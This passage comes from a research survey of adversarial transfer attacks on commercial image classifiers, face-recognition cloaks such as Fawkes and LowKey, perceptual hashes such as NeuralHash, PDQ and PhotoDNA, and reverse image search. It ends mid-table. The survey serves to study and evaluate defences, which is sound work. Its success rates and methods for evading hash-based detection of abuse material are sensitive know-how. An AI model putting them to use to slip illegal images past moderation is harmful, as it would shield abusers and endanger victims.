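The perturbation therefore has to work at many scales. Scaling alone improved targeted transfer more than any other simple change that Liu, Peng and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the fact that developers usually train vision models on randomly cropped and resized pictures. Models from different companies thus learn to recognise objects at different scales, and a perturbation that still works after rescaling on one model is likely to do so on another.

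They set the attack's parameters without feedback from any target, by measuring how well the perturbations still fooled the surrogate after rotation, scaling and other changes. They argue that many supposedly query-free attacks are not strictly so, because their designers used feedback from the target models to choose or tune the method.

On three commercial services, S4ST had the following average success rates over 500 pictures per service.

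| Service | ResNet-50 surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 55.0% | 86.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 66.8% | 93.0% |
| Baidu | 87.0% | 96.0% |

Loose matching probably inflates some of these figures, but it is unlikely to account for most of them, because the same lists rarely produced a match for "street sign" with SASD-WS on Google. The 2016 attack on Clarifai succeeded 18% of the time, using an ensemble and much larger perturbations. Private training data evidently no longer prevents targeted transfer, at least at 16/255 and when the attacker can choose the target label from ImageNet.

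The results also suggest that these services did not use strong adversarial training. When Liu, Peng and colleagues ran the same ensemble attack on adversarially trained ImageNet models, targeted success depended heavily on the size of the perturbations used in training. The targeted success rate was only 4.5% against the model trained with the largest per-pixel perturbations, though the attack still made that model misclassify 36.3% of the pictures it had first classified correctly.

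S4ST's perturbations can be noticeable. They often redraw parts of the picture to resemble the chosen object, so a bird's crest, for example, begins to look like church windows. Liu, Peng and colleagues see a tension between making perturbations transfer and keeping them invisible, and suggest that defenders could use such traces to detect targeted attacks.

### Rates that go out of date

A vendor can replace its model without telling customers, so each rate describes a service only at the time of the test. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much the services have changed. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports an average of 35% for M3D on Google, close to the 38% reported in 2022. The similar averages are weak evidence that Google's service had not become much harder to attack, because each covers only five labels.

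The same work gives 57% for S4ST with one surrogate and 70% with several. Liu, Peng and colleagues report 55% and 86%, respectively. The difference between 70% and 86% could come from changes to the attack, the surrogates or Google's model, and the published rates are not enough to distinguish these causes.

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports a more recent test on Google but shows only a few selected examples. In these examples, Google returned the chosen label for every altered picture, including "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. They show that targeted transfer was still possible but not how often it worked, so the current success rates on Google, Azure, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba are unknown. Measuring them would require sending the same pictures to each service again, along with the clean originals and versions with random noise of equal size.

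## Face recognition and photo cloaks, 2020 to 2026

Cloud companies also sell face recognition, and since 2020 researchers have used transfer attacks on these services to protect privacy. A cloak is a perturbation that a person adds to their own photos before posting them, so that anyone who collects the photos cannot use them to recognise that person elsewhere. In this report's terms, the person is the attacker and the face recogniser is the target. The person has to compute the cloak on surrogate models and cannot change it once someone has copied the photo.

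### How a similarity score becomes a decision

The gender classifiers that Mao and colleagues attacked choose between two labels. A face recogniser often has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it usually compares faces instead:

1. A detector finds the face and locates landmarks such as the eyes.
2. Software rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. This step is called alignment.
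3. A neural network, the feature extractor, converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Photos of the same person should have similar embeddings.
4. The system compares two embeddings a and b, often by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖₂ · ‖b‖₂)

Systems use embeddings in three main ways.

- Verification checks whether two photos show the same person, for example to unlock a phone. It reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
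- Identification compares a new photo, the probe, with a gallery of labelled photos. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the closest gallery photo shows the right person. Rank-50 accuracy requires only that the right person appear among the 50 closest.
- A trained classifier learns one label per person from labelled photos, such as photos scraped from social media, and gives each new photo one of those labels.

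A cloak can lower the similarity without changing the decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a cloak lowers the similarity between two photos of Alice from 0.80 to 0.40. Verification still reports a match. If the cloak lowers the similarity to 0.25, verification fails, but identification still ranks Alice first if everyone else in the gallery scores below 0.25. Even if ten other people score higher, an investigator who looks through the 50 closest photos may find her.

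### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed a cloak mainly against trained classifiers. For each of the user's photos x, their software takes a photo x_T of a very different person and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖ Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ) ‖₂, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < ρ

Φ is the surrogate feature extractor, and DSSIM estimates how visible the change is. The limit ρ was 0.007. A classifier trained on the cloaked photos associates the user's name with embeddings close to the other person's. An ordinary photo of the user then has an embedding far from those, so the classifier labels it as someone whose embeddings are closer. This works only if the classifier was trained on enough other people. In one test, the protection rate (the share of the user's ordinary photos that the classifier misidentified) was 68% with two people and over 99% with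 more than six.

Cloaks computed on an ordinary feature extractor shifted photos' embeddings much less on a different extractor. Shan and colleagues therefore adversarially trained the surrogate extractors, and the "robust" cloaks computed on them protected at least 95% of photos on every extractor they tested.

LowKey is a cloak for gallery photos. It does not use another person's face, but moves the embedding of each gallery photo away from its original position so that it no longer matches other photos of the same person. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, compute the cloaked photo x′ by maximising, in simplified form,

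(1/2n) · Σᵢ [ dᵢ(x, x′) + dᵢ(x, G(x′)) ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here dᵢ is the distance between surrogate i's embeddings of two photos after alignment, n is the number of surrogates, G blurs the photo, and LPIPS penalises visible changes. The blurred term helps the cloak survive smoothing. Using aligned faces fits the cloak to the picture a recogniser would process.

LowKey makes its cloaks with four surrogate models. Cherepanova and colleagues tested the cloaks on four smaller extractors that had related architectures and were trained on the same photos. Rank-50 accuracy fell from about 97% to between 2.4% and 4.2%. Cloaks made with a single small surrogate were less reliable, and left accuracy as high as 53.0% on one extractor.

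### Tests on Azure, Rekognition and Face++

Shan and colleagues collected 82 photos of one of Fawkes's developers. They uploaded 50 to each of three commercial services, with or without cloaks, and used the other 32 as uncloaked test photos. The table gives the share of test photos that each service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Cloak from an ordinary surrogate | Cloak from an adversarially trained surrogate |
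|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The difference between the two kinds of cloak is strong evidence that the surrogate mattered on Rekognition and Face++. The 100% rates are much less certain. Even if the 32 test photos were independent, 32 successes would be consistent with a true rate of 89%. The photos were also all of one person, so they can't show how well cloaks work for other people.

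Cherepanova and colleagues ran a much larger test on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 celebrity photos. They cloaked every gallery photo of 100 randomly chosen people and kept a tenth of each person's photos as uncloaked probes. The Rekognition gallery also included one million photos of other people. The Azure gallery included only the 530 celebrities, and Azure updated its model on the uploaded photos. The table shows how many probes each service recognised.

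| Service and measure | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, rank-1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, rank-50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, rank-1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes prevented about 17% of rank-1 identifications on Rekognition and 18% on Azure, after adjusting for probes that the services missed even without cloaking. At rank 50, it made almost no difference. LowKey prevented nearly all identifications at both ranks.

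Different scoring rules may explain part of the disagreement about Fawkes. According to Shan and colleagues, Rekognition returned a match only when the similarity score exceeded a threshold, so a cloak could succeed just by lowering the score below that threshold. Cherepanova and colleagues looked at the closest gallery photos, so a cloak succeeded only if other people's photos ranked ahead of the user's. They also tested 100 people instead of one and used the publicly released software at its strongest setting.

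### Recognisers that adapt or wait

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no cloak can give lasting protection, because the user has to act first. Once the user publishes a cloaked photo, a company can scrape it, keep it for years and later choose a recogniser with knowledge of the cloak. To keep working, the cloak would have to fool every recogniser developed while the person's face remains recognisable.

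The experiments testing the argument used FaceScrub. In each one, all of one celebrity's published photos were cloaked. A recogniser then compared uncloaked test photos with the whole collection and returned the name on the closest match. The results are averages over 20 celebrities.

An adaptive recogniser needs only the ability to run the public cloaking tool:

1. Collect labelled photos of other people.
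2. Run the photos through the tool to obtain cloaked versions.
3. Train a feature extractor to recognise each person in both versions.
4. Use the extractor on cloaked photos of new people.

On an ordinary extractor, LowKey and the two versions of Fawkes caused 55% to 77% error, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Training an extractor on pairs of cloaked and uncloaked photos of 265 other people reduced the error for cloaked users to no more than the average user's. This is easier than adversarial training against new attacks, because a published cloak cannot be adapted to the new extractor.

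The company can also filter out cloaked photos and use any that remain. A detector trained on 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, for both LowKey and the strongest version of Fawkes, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes also worked well on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of Fawkes photos.

A company that knows nothing about cloaks might still defeat them by waiting for a better recogniser. Cloaks from Fawkes 0.3, released in July 2020, substantially raised errors only on the extractor used to compute them. Cloaks from version 1.0, released in April 2021, caused 100% error on the extractor used to compute them and worked on several older extractors, but failed on MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier.

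LowKey still worked on MagFace, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues turned to CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. The original CLIP had an error rate of 17% on uncloaked faces and 29% on LowKey users. Further training on faces cut its error on uncloaked faces to below 5% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. A model made from a weighted average of the two versions' parameters had an error rate of 8% on uncloaked faces and 16% on LowKey users. LowKey thus prevented recognition of about 9% of the photos that the averaged model would otherwise have recognised, assuming that cloaking corrected none of the model's existing errors.

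The CLIP result is weaker evidence for waiting than the MagFace result, because a company unaware of cloaks would probably have chosen the more accurate version of CLIP, which was more vulnerable to LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest running MagFace first and using a more cloak-resistant extractor only when MagFace finds no confident match. This combination kept accuracy high, but a company would have little reason to set it up unless it expected cloaks.

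They also tested the effect of time on attacks against ordinary image classifiers. Perturbations of up to 16/255, computed on four models available in 2015, reduced the accuracy of a 2015 ResNet-101 from 76% to 8%, but that of a 2020 vision transformer only from 83% to 57%. Success on current models is therefore a poor guide to success on later ones. The two models also differed in architecture, however, so old perturbations will not necessarily keep losing strength.

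### Photos that are already online

Updating the cloaking software protects only photos that the user has not yet published. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this by cloaking half of a person's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and half with version 1.0. On the extractor where version 1.0 alone caused 100% error, the mixture caused only 6%. The recogniser can identify the person in a new photo from just one useful photo close to it, and the photos with the older cloak provided many.

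A single unprotected photo also greatly reduced protection. Shan and colleagues had found a similar weakness with trained classifiers, where protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the training photos were uncloaked. They proposed a second account containing photos of someone else, altered so that their embeddings would resemble those of the user's real photos. This kept protection above 87% when fewer than 31% of the user's photos had leaked, provided the user knew which extractor the company used.

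Cloaking can't help people whose photos were already in a company's collection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a company could use photos published before cloaks existed, and they therefore recommend legal restrictions on face recognition. A cloaking tool could add secret randomness for each user, which might stop an adaptive recogniser from learning the cloak's pattern, but the company could still wait for a better recognition model.

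The experiments used carefully labelled, pre-aligned celebrity photos, which probably made recognition easier than it would be on scraped photos. But counting only the closest match favoured the cloaks. The main argument depends on the company's ability to choose its recogniser after seeing the photo, not on the exact error rates.

The order is reversed if people can alter the photo submitted for recognition. The company then has to deploy its recogniser first, and the person can adapt the perturbation to it. Cloak users rarely have this advantage, because they don't control photos taken by security cameras or strangers.

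### The developers' replies and updates

Shan and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that Fawkes was not future-proof and that a later technique could expose photos already cloaked. In one of their tests, a recogniser with much stronger adversarial training reduced protection to 64%. A more visible cloak restored it to 100%, but users would have had to apply it before publishing their photos. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, Ben Zhao, one of the developers, expected "short term countermeasures" but still predicted a lasting role for such tools.

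According to the Indian news outlet NDTV, Fawkes temporarily stopped working on Microsoft Azure, and Emily Wenger, one of its developers, said the team did not know what had happened. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* dates the change to early 2021 and says the developers reported evidence of adversarial training against Fawkes. The cause remains uncertain because outsiders could not inspect Microsoft's model. The developers updated Fawkes to work on Azure again, which Wenger described as part of an arms race. The update could not alter photos that Azure's customers had already stored.

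Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) lists newer surrogate extractors and random selection among models. BGR reports that Fawkes had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022 and was still available to download in early 2026, but that it is unclear how well it works now.

### Evasion and impersonation on newer recognisers

Later cloaks often target verification, in which a service compares two faces. In a dodging attack, the cloaked photo should no longer match the person it shows. In an impersonation attack, which is much like a targeted attack on a classifier, the photo should match a specific other person.

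*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 cloaking methods published since 2021 and found that researchers had often tested them on unrealistic images. A deployed system aligns the face first, but researchers evaluated only one method, TIP-IM, on aligned faces. They tested most of the others on whole photos or rough face crops shrunk to the size the recogniser required.

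They then scored the same cloaked photos both ways. The table gives dodging success on 1,000 photos. The momentum attack, which won the 2017 competition, has a budget of 16/255. The researchers' own face-weighted attack concentrates its perturbation on the face. The last column uses new cloaks computed partly through the alignment step.

| Attack | Recognisers | Whole photo | Aligned face | Aligned face, cloak computed through alignment |
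|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Four older models | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Face-weighted | Four older models | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Momentum | Three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Face-weighted | Three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

All the surrogates were older models, and each was left out when it was the target. Realistic processing almost eliminated the momentum attack's success against the newer models, but computing the cloak through alignment restored most of it, so attacks can still transfer to newer recognisers.

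The loss comes mainly from resizing. Alignment makes the face about 1.28 times as large as whole-photo resizing does, so the recogniser samples different pixel positions. Shifting these positions by half an output pixel lowered the momentum attack's success rate by as much as 55.5 percentage points, because its fine pattern fitted only one sampling grid. TIP-IM, whose developers computed cloaks on aligned faces, had the opposite problem, succeeding on 42.9% of aligned faces but only 17.8% of whole photos. The unrealistic test therefore also ranked methods incorrectly.

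Ten of the 13 methods also reused the same four thresholds, supposedly chosen so that only 1% of pairs of different people would match. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that 2.3% to 5.4% of such pairs matched on whole photos. For a recogniser called MobileFace, the copied threshold was 0.302, but the correct value for whole photos was 0.402. A similarity of 0.35 would therefore count as a match only under the copied threshold.

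A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods, correcting the thresholds lowered AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. They could not reproduce the 75.79% originally reported for DiffAM, so their figures do not directly correct that result.

Dodging also succeeded much less often on commercial services than in whole-photo tests. The momentum attack succeeded on 72.0% of photos in the whole-photo test but on 13.1% with Face++, close to the 13.0% in the laboratory test with aligned faces. On Rekognition, two attacks with laboratory success rates of 100% and 72% succeeded 18% and 8% of the time. Including the alignment step when computing cloaks raised success on Face++ by 27.3 percentage points for one attack and 43.4 for the other.

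A vendor's threshold may not have the advertised error rate on a researcher's photos. Face++ documents one threshold as having a 0.1% false match rate, but at that threshold it matched 1.7% of 300 pairs of different people. With so few pairs, the true rate for such photos could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.8%, but that whole range is above the documented rate.

Most of these dodging tests compared a cloaked photo with its own uncloaked original. A real gallery would usually contain other photos of the person. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this case with 142 people who each had one to nine other photos. Alignment still reduced the momentum attack's success by 27.5 points, compared with 37.5 points when they compared the cloaked photo with its original.

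Cloaked photos can also match each other. *Protego* (2025) describes a cloak that addresses searches of a gallery using a cloaked photo. In its tests, a search retrieved 71.68% of the person's photos without the cloak and 18.09% with it. Without the part of the method that makes a person's cloaked photos differ from one another, the rate rose to 78.52%, higher than with no cloak. Fawkes may share this weakness because it moves all of a user's photos towards one other person.

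Parlayıcı and colleagues did not retest Fawkes or LowKey. LowKey avoids the alignment problem because its developers included alignment when computing the cloak. But LowKey's rates on Rekognition and Azure date from January 2021, and the Azure episode shows that a service's response to a cloak can change without warning.

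## Perceptual hashes and image search, 2021 to 2026

Many online services use perceptual hashes to check whether two files show the same picture, for example to trace a stolen photo or block a known illegal image. A perceptual hash is a short code meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits a picture. Hash matching finds only copies of pictures already on a list, whereas the moderation classifiers described earlier also classify new ones.

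### Two ways to compute a hash

pHash is a simple hash based on coarse and fine patterns. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, describe it as follows:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale, blur it and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Express the result X as a mixture of wave patterns by computing M·X·Mᵀ, where the rows of M are cosine waves of increasing frequency. JPEG compression uses the same transform.
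3. Keep the strengths of 64 coarse patterns.
4. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 64-bit code. Resizing and compression mostly affect the fine patterns, so they change few bits.

NeuralHash uses a neural network instead. Apple announced it in 2021 as part of a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material on people's devices before the pictures reached its iCloud service. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, explain that the network turns a picture x into a list of 128 numbers, z. Apple trained it to give similar lists for edited versions of one picture and different lists for different pictures. A fixed matrix B then produces 96 bits:

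hᵢ(x) = 1 if (B·z)ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each bit records which side of a plane z lies on. Two similar lists usually fall on the same side of most planes, so their codes differ in few bits.

### The matching threshold

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. A system reports a match when this distance is at most a threshold T. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a known picture so that it no longer matches its stored code. In a collision attack, an attacker alters an unrelated picture so that it matches a stored code. Evasion resembles an untargeted attack on a classifier, and a collision resembles a targeted one.

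In an invented example, a recompressed copy of a known picture differs from the stored code in 4 bits, a cropped copy in 9 and an unrelated photo in 12. A threshold of 2 misses both copies, 6 catches only the recompressed copy, 10 catches both, and 14 also flags the unrelated photo. Raising the threshold makes evasion harder, because the attacker has to change more bits, but it makes collisions easier. To make the unrelated photo match, an attacker would have to change 6 bits at a threshold of 6 but only 2 at a threshold of 10.

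Accidental matches also become more common as the database grows. If all 64-bit codes were equally likely, an unrelated picture would match at least one of N stored codes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p = Σₖ₌₀ᵀ C(64, k) / 2⁶⁴

C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. Jain and colleagues measured the real rate with 100,000 ImageNet pictures in the database and 500,000 others as queries. The table compares the calculated and measured rates for pHash. The first three measured rates come from their estimates of how many images a system would wrongly flag each day if it checked the 4.5 billion sent on WhatsApp.

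| Threshold | Chance of a false match, random codes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | Almost 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 14 | 30% | 73% |

Real codes cluster, so accidental matches are more common than the formula predicts. But the false matches reported at the two lowest thresholds may be near-duplicate photos rather than hashing errors. Jain and colleagues assumed that no two ImageNet pictures look alike. With 500,000 stored pictures, four of their five hashes had false-match rates between 0.55% and 0.59% at the lowest threshold. Such different hashes would be unlikely to make accidental errors equally often, so near-duplicates in ImageNet probably explain most of these matches. If so, the team's estimate that even strict pHash matching would wrongly flag about 5 million WhatsApp images a day is too high.

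### Attacks on a copy of the hash

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and rebuilt it. Across 100,000 pictures, their version produced the same hashes as a separately extracted copy, except for one bit in one hash. They therefore attacked the function Apple had shipped, with full access to its gradients, and didn't need to transfer attacks from a surrogate model.

For the collision test, they used the codes of 20,580 dog photos in place of the real database, tried to make 10,000 ImageNet pictures match one of them in all 96 bits, and succeeded with 90.81%. The test was easier than matching one particular code, because each picture's target was the most similar code in the database. If the codes were random, a particular code would share about 48 bits with the picture, and the nearest of 20,580 would share about 67. Someone attacking Apple's system would also have needed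 codes from the real database, which Apple planned to store on devices only in encrypted form.

The collisions required large changes. The biggest change to any colour value in a picture was, on average, at least 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with the limit of 16 in most ImageNet studies. Struppek and colleagues describe the resulting patches of colour as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable.

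Evasion needed much less. Three kinds of attack changed at least one bit of the code for 98.2% to 100% of pictures, and the most successful altered no colour value by more than about one level on average. One changed bit is enough only if the system requires an exact match. In a stricter test, the attack changed more than half of the bits in every picture's code. The codes of unrelated pictures also differ in about half of their bits, so no useful threshold would have caught these copies. The altered pictures still had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

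The choice of threshold matters more for ordinary editing. Across 1.28 million pictures, common edits changed about 1% to 37% of the bits on average, depending on the edit. Moderate JPEG compression changed about 2%, or two of the 96 bits, so a system that required exact matches would probably miss many compressed copies.

Jain and colleagues tested evasion on five simpler hashes, including pHash and PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Facebook published in 2019. Their attacker could not inspect the hash algorithm but could obtain the code for any picture, as a user might if their phone computed the codes. They attacked 1,000 pictures in each of ten rounds, at four thresholds per hash, and failed on only one picture with one hash.

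They call most of the changes imperceptible, but the changes were not small by the standards of transfer research. At the highest thresholds, an average change of 0.10 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to evade PDQ for 73.3% of pictures and the other hashes for 83.7% to 100%. That is about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, similar to the perturbations that Liu and colleagues used against Clarifai in 2016. Lower thresholds required smaller changes.

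For a version of pHash that keeps the pattern strengths as numbers instead of bits, Jain and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every attack. If A is the matrix that converts the shrunken picture into the hash and δ is the change to that picture, then

‖A·δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The distance between two hashes is never greater than the distance between the pictures. At the highest threshold, 1.6, an attacker must therefore change a picture of 32 by 32 pixels by at least 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel on average, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, to avoid a match. But a system with that threshold wrongly flagged 14.8% of unrelated pictures, which is too many for the guarantee to be usable.

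Adding attacked copies to the database would not help much. When Jain and colleagues attacked each of 100 pictures 50 times, the codes for a picture's altered copies differed from one another by about as much as the threshold, so storing one copy would often fail to catch the next.

Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, studied collisions on PDQ and on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash made of 144 numbers. Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's design secret, so the team used a leaked program that appears to be genuine. Their attacker knows the target's hash but not the target picture, and has to keep the altered picture recognisable. They tested 30 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. On PDQ, all 30 attacks came within the threshold of 90 bits. On PhotoDNA, 17 reached the threshold in the main test, and up to 27 did in a comparison of several versions of the attack.

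Prokos and colleagues used a generous PDQ threshold of 90 bits. They set it by comparing 157 different photos with each other, and the closest pair differed by 92 bits. A real database involves far more comparisons. Estimates by Jain and colleagues imply that, at this threshold, more than a third of unrelated pictures would match one of 100,000 stored codes by accident, so a service could not use it with a large database. The attack still achieved something that would rarely happen by chance, because matching one chosen code is harder than matching any of 100,000. Prokos and colleagues also produced exact PDQ collisions, but with heavy visible noise. Their PhotoDNA result is more worrying, because one picture came much closer to its target than the threshold required while losing little quality.

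### Transfer from one hash to another

These attackers all had a copy of the hash they wanted to fool. There is less evidence on attacks computed on a surrogate.

In the most direct test of whether collisions transfer, Prokos and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA's codes and computed collisions on the network. None of these pictures reached the threshold on PhotoDNA itself. By contrast, *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) reports collisions that transfer between hashes of different lengths and between different neural networks. The difference may be because neural hashes share internal features with each other but not with PhotoDNA, which compares the strength of edges in different parts of a picture.

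Evasion transfers more easily, since the attacker only has to move the code away from its old value. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) computed evasion attacks on pHash and tested them on four other simple hashes. They stored the original pictures in a database and searched for them with the altered versions. Every search on pHash failed. On the other hashes, 32% to 66% of searches failed, rising to 64% to 90% with attacks designed to transfer.

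*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's devices, argues that a change that confuses one perceptual hash will probably confuse many others. Experiments by Hao and colleagues support this for evasion that transfers between simple hashes, but they do not show that a collision computed on one hash would work on another.

### Reverse image search

Reverse image search engines take a picture and return web pages that contain it or similar versions. People use them to expose fake dating profiles and to find the original of a manipulated news photo. Hao and colleagues altered pictures using a local copy of pHash and submitted them to TinEye, Google, Bing and Yandex, without knowing how those engines matched pictures.

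They first compared six attacks on five photos of faces. The one they later chose had little effect on Google, which still returned a correct match among its first ten results for all five photos, while TinEye did so for three. They then made this attack stronger and tested it on 50 photos, checking up to 50 results per search by hand. The table shows how often the first ten results included a correct match. The last column gives the attack's estimated success on photos that the engine had found before the attack, assuming the alteration never helped a search.

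| Search engine | Original photo | Altered photo | Estimated attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 63% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 33% |

Hao and colleagues report a 100% success rate on Bing, but Bing failed on 66% of the original photos, so that rate is based on only 17 photos. Their 64% success rate on Google barely changes when photos that failed before the attack are excluded.

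The first round's results guided the choice of attack and its strength, so the experiment was not strictly query-free. The attack also combined an optimised perturbation with an ordinary edit. Searching with the edit alone would show how much the perturbation contributed. This comparison would be especially useful for the second round, which used a stronger edit.

In a separate case study, Hao and colleagues altered a misleadingly cropped photo of a Pennsylvania election worker. Google found 160 matches for the unaltered crop, 11 for one altered version, and none for a second, more heavily altered version. A reader searching with either altered version would have had more trouble finding the news report that explained the scene. Hao and colleagues suggest that a browser extension could search with several randomly altered copies of a picture. In a preliminary test on Google, this method found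 more correct matches.

### A second hash and human review

Apple planned further checks on NeuralHash matches. Its system would let the company see low-resolution copies of the matching pictures only after an account had enough matches. In response to concerns about collisions, Apple said that a second, independent hash on its servers would then check those copies, and that human reviewers would examine any that still matched.

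The secret second hash is a good safeguard against false accusations. An attacker could inspect NeuralHash on a device but not the second hash, so a NeuralHash collision would have to transfer to it. If 1% of collisions did, for example, the success rate would fall from 90.81% to about 0.9%. The failed PhotoDNA surrogate suggests that such transfer can be difficult, although one failed method doesn't show how a different secret hash would perform.

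The extra checks don't prevent evasion, because a picture that evades NeuralHash never reaches them. Requiring several matches has the same weakness. Jain and colleagues modelled two people who each send 1,000 pictures. One sends no illegal pictures, while the other sends 100 altered to evade detection. With PDQ, both were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the altered pictures matched the database about as often as innocent ones did.

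Critics also objected that the checks require someone to see the pictures. Struppek and colleagues accepted that a secret server-side hash would make collision attacks less effective, but pointed out that the provider would have to be able to decrypt the pictures, which undermines the promised privacy. Prokos and colleagues made a similar argument about messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which is meant to keep messages secret even from the provider. On such a service, a false match exposes a private picture even if a reviewer then rejects the match. They also warned that attackers could infiltrate the provider, and cited the prosecution of Twitter employees accused of spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

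Apple's safeguards and the critics' objections therefore concern different harms. Human review can prevent a wrongful report to the police, but it exposes private pictures to the reviewer. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

### Deployed hashes and newer tests

Hash matching remained common on company servers, where the provider can already read the pictures. According to Prokos and colleagues, companies were using PhotoDNA and PDQ in 2023 to scan billions of images a year, and PhotoDNA's users included Microsoft, Cloudflare and Dropbox. US providers must manually examine suspected abuse material before reporting it. Providers also restrict access to the databases, and the thresholds used with PhotoDNA are secret. The laboratory success rates therefore don't directly measure the share of altered pictures these services would miss or wrongly flag.

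Later research has tried to strengthen existing hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) considers both evasion and attempts to reconstruct a picture from its hash code, and proposes perturbing the codes as a defence. *Double Down on Defense* (August 2026) introduced DualShield, which aims to make a hash harder to evade without retraining it.

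Stronger protection against evasion could easily make a hash match more unrelated pictures, so the collision rate is an important check. With DualShield, the rate stayed at 0% for NeuralHash and three other hashes, and fell from 0.1% to 0% for a fifth. For C-PDQ, it was 100% with and without DualShield, which makes that hash useless for finding copies, however well it resists evasion. DualShield also alters the picture, visibly changing its texture for two of the hashes, and reducing these changes weakens the protection.

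## Benchmarks and equal-budget re-evaluations, 2022 to 2026

Papers that introduce a transfer attack nearly always report that it beats earlier ones. Readers can rarely check this from the papers alone, because each team chooses its own baselines, targets and settings. Since 2022, several groups have rerun many attacks under uniform conditions, and some of the reported improvements disappeared. Results also differ between benchmarks, in one case by almost 50 percentage points for the same attack and budget.

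### How an attack can look better without being better

Extra computation is the easiest advantage to overlook. An attack that takes T steps, averages the gradient over m altered copies of the picture at each step and uses s surrogates needs

T · m · s

gradients. The momentum attack that won the 2017 competition needs 10 when it takes ten steps on one surrogate. MIG, with the 20 copies that Awad and colleagues used, needs 200. If MIG does better, the credit may belong to the number of copies and not to MIG's particular way of making them.

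DIM and DEM show how large this effect can be. DIM randomly resizes and pads the picture once per step, while DEM averages the gradient over several copies resized by different factors. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the average success rate was 49.6% for DIM and 68.1% for DEM. When each attack of this kind uses the same number of copies, DIM has outperformed several of its successors. To equalise computation fairly, the attack that uses less needs more copies per step rather than more steps, because extra steps can overfit a perturbation to the surrogate.

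A better surrogate can also raise an attack's success rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran OPS on two surrogates with a perturbation limit of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fooled the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B on 65.0% and 67.2% of images. With ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, the rates were 92.8% and 96.6%. A paper that used the newer surrogate for its own attack and the older one for a rival attack could therefore report a gain of nearly 30 points without improving the attack.

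Weak baselines have a similar effect. AI-FGTM, a 2022 attack, averaged 36.3% in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. That is almost nine points better than the plain iterative attack, I-FGSM, but slightly worse than the 2017 momentum attack, MI-FGSM, which averaged 38.3%.

Attacks with the same per-pixel limit can change a picture by different amounts. With a limit of 16, an attack that changes every value by 16 has a root mean square change of 16, while one that changes a quarter of the values by 16 and the rest by 4 has a root mean square change of about 8.7. Attacks under the same limit differ greatly in visibility, and those that transfer better tend to be easier to see.

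Which attack performs best can depend on the choice of targets. The table averages the results of Wang, Ge and colleagues over three groups of targets, leaving out the ResNet-50 surrogate. VMI-FGSM adds momentum to an average gradient over random points near the picture. RAP looks for perturbations that keep working when the picture changes slightly, and the patch-wise attack spreads any change above the limit to neighbouring pixels.

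| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
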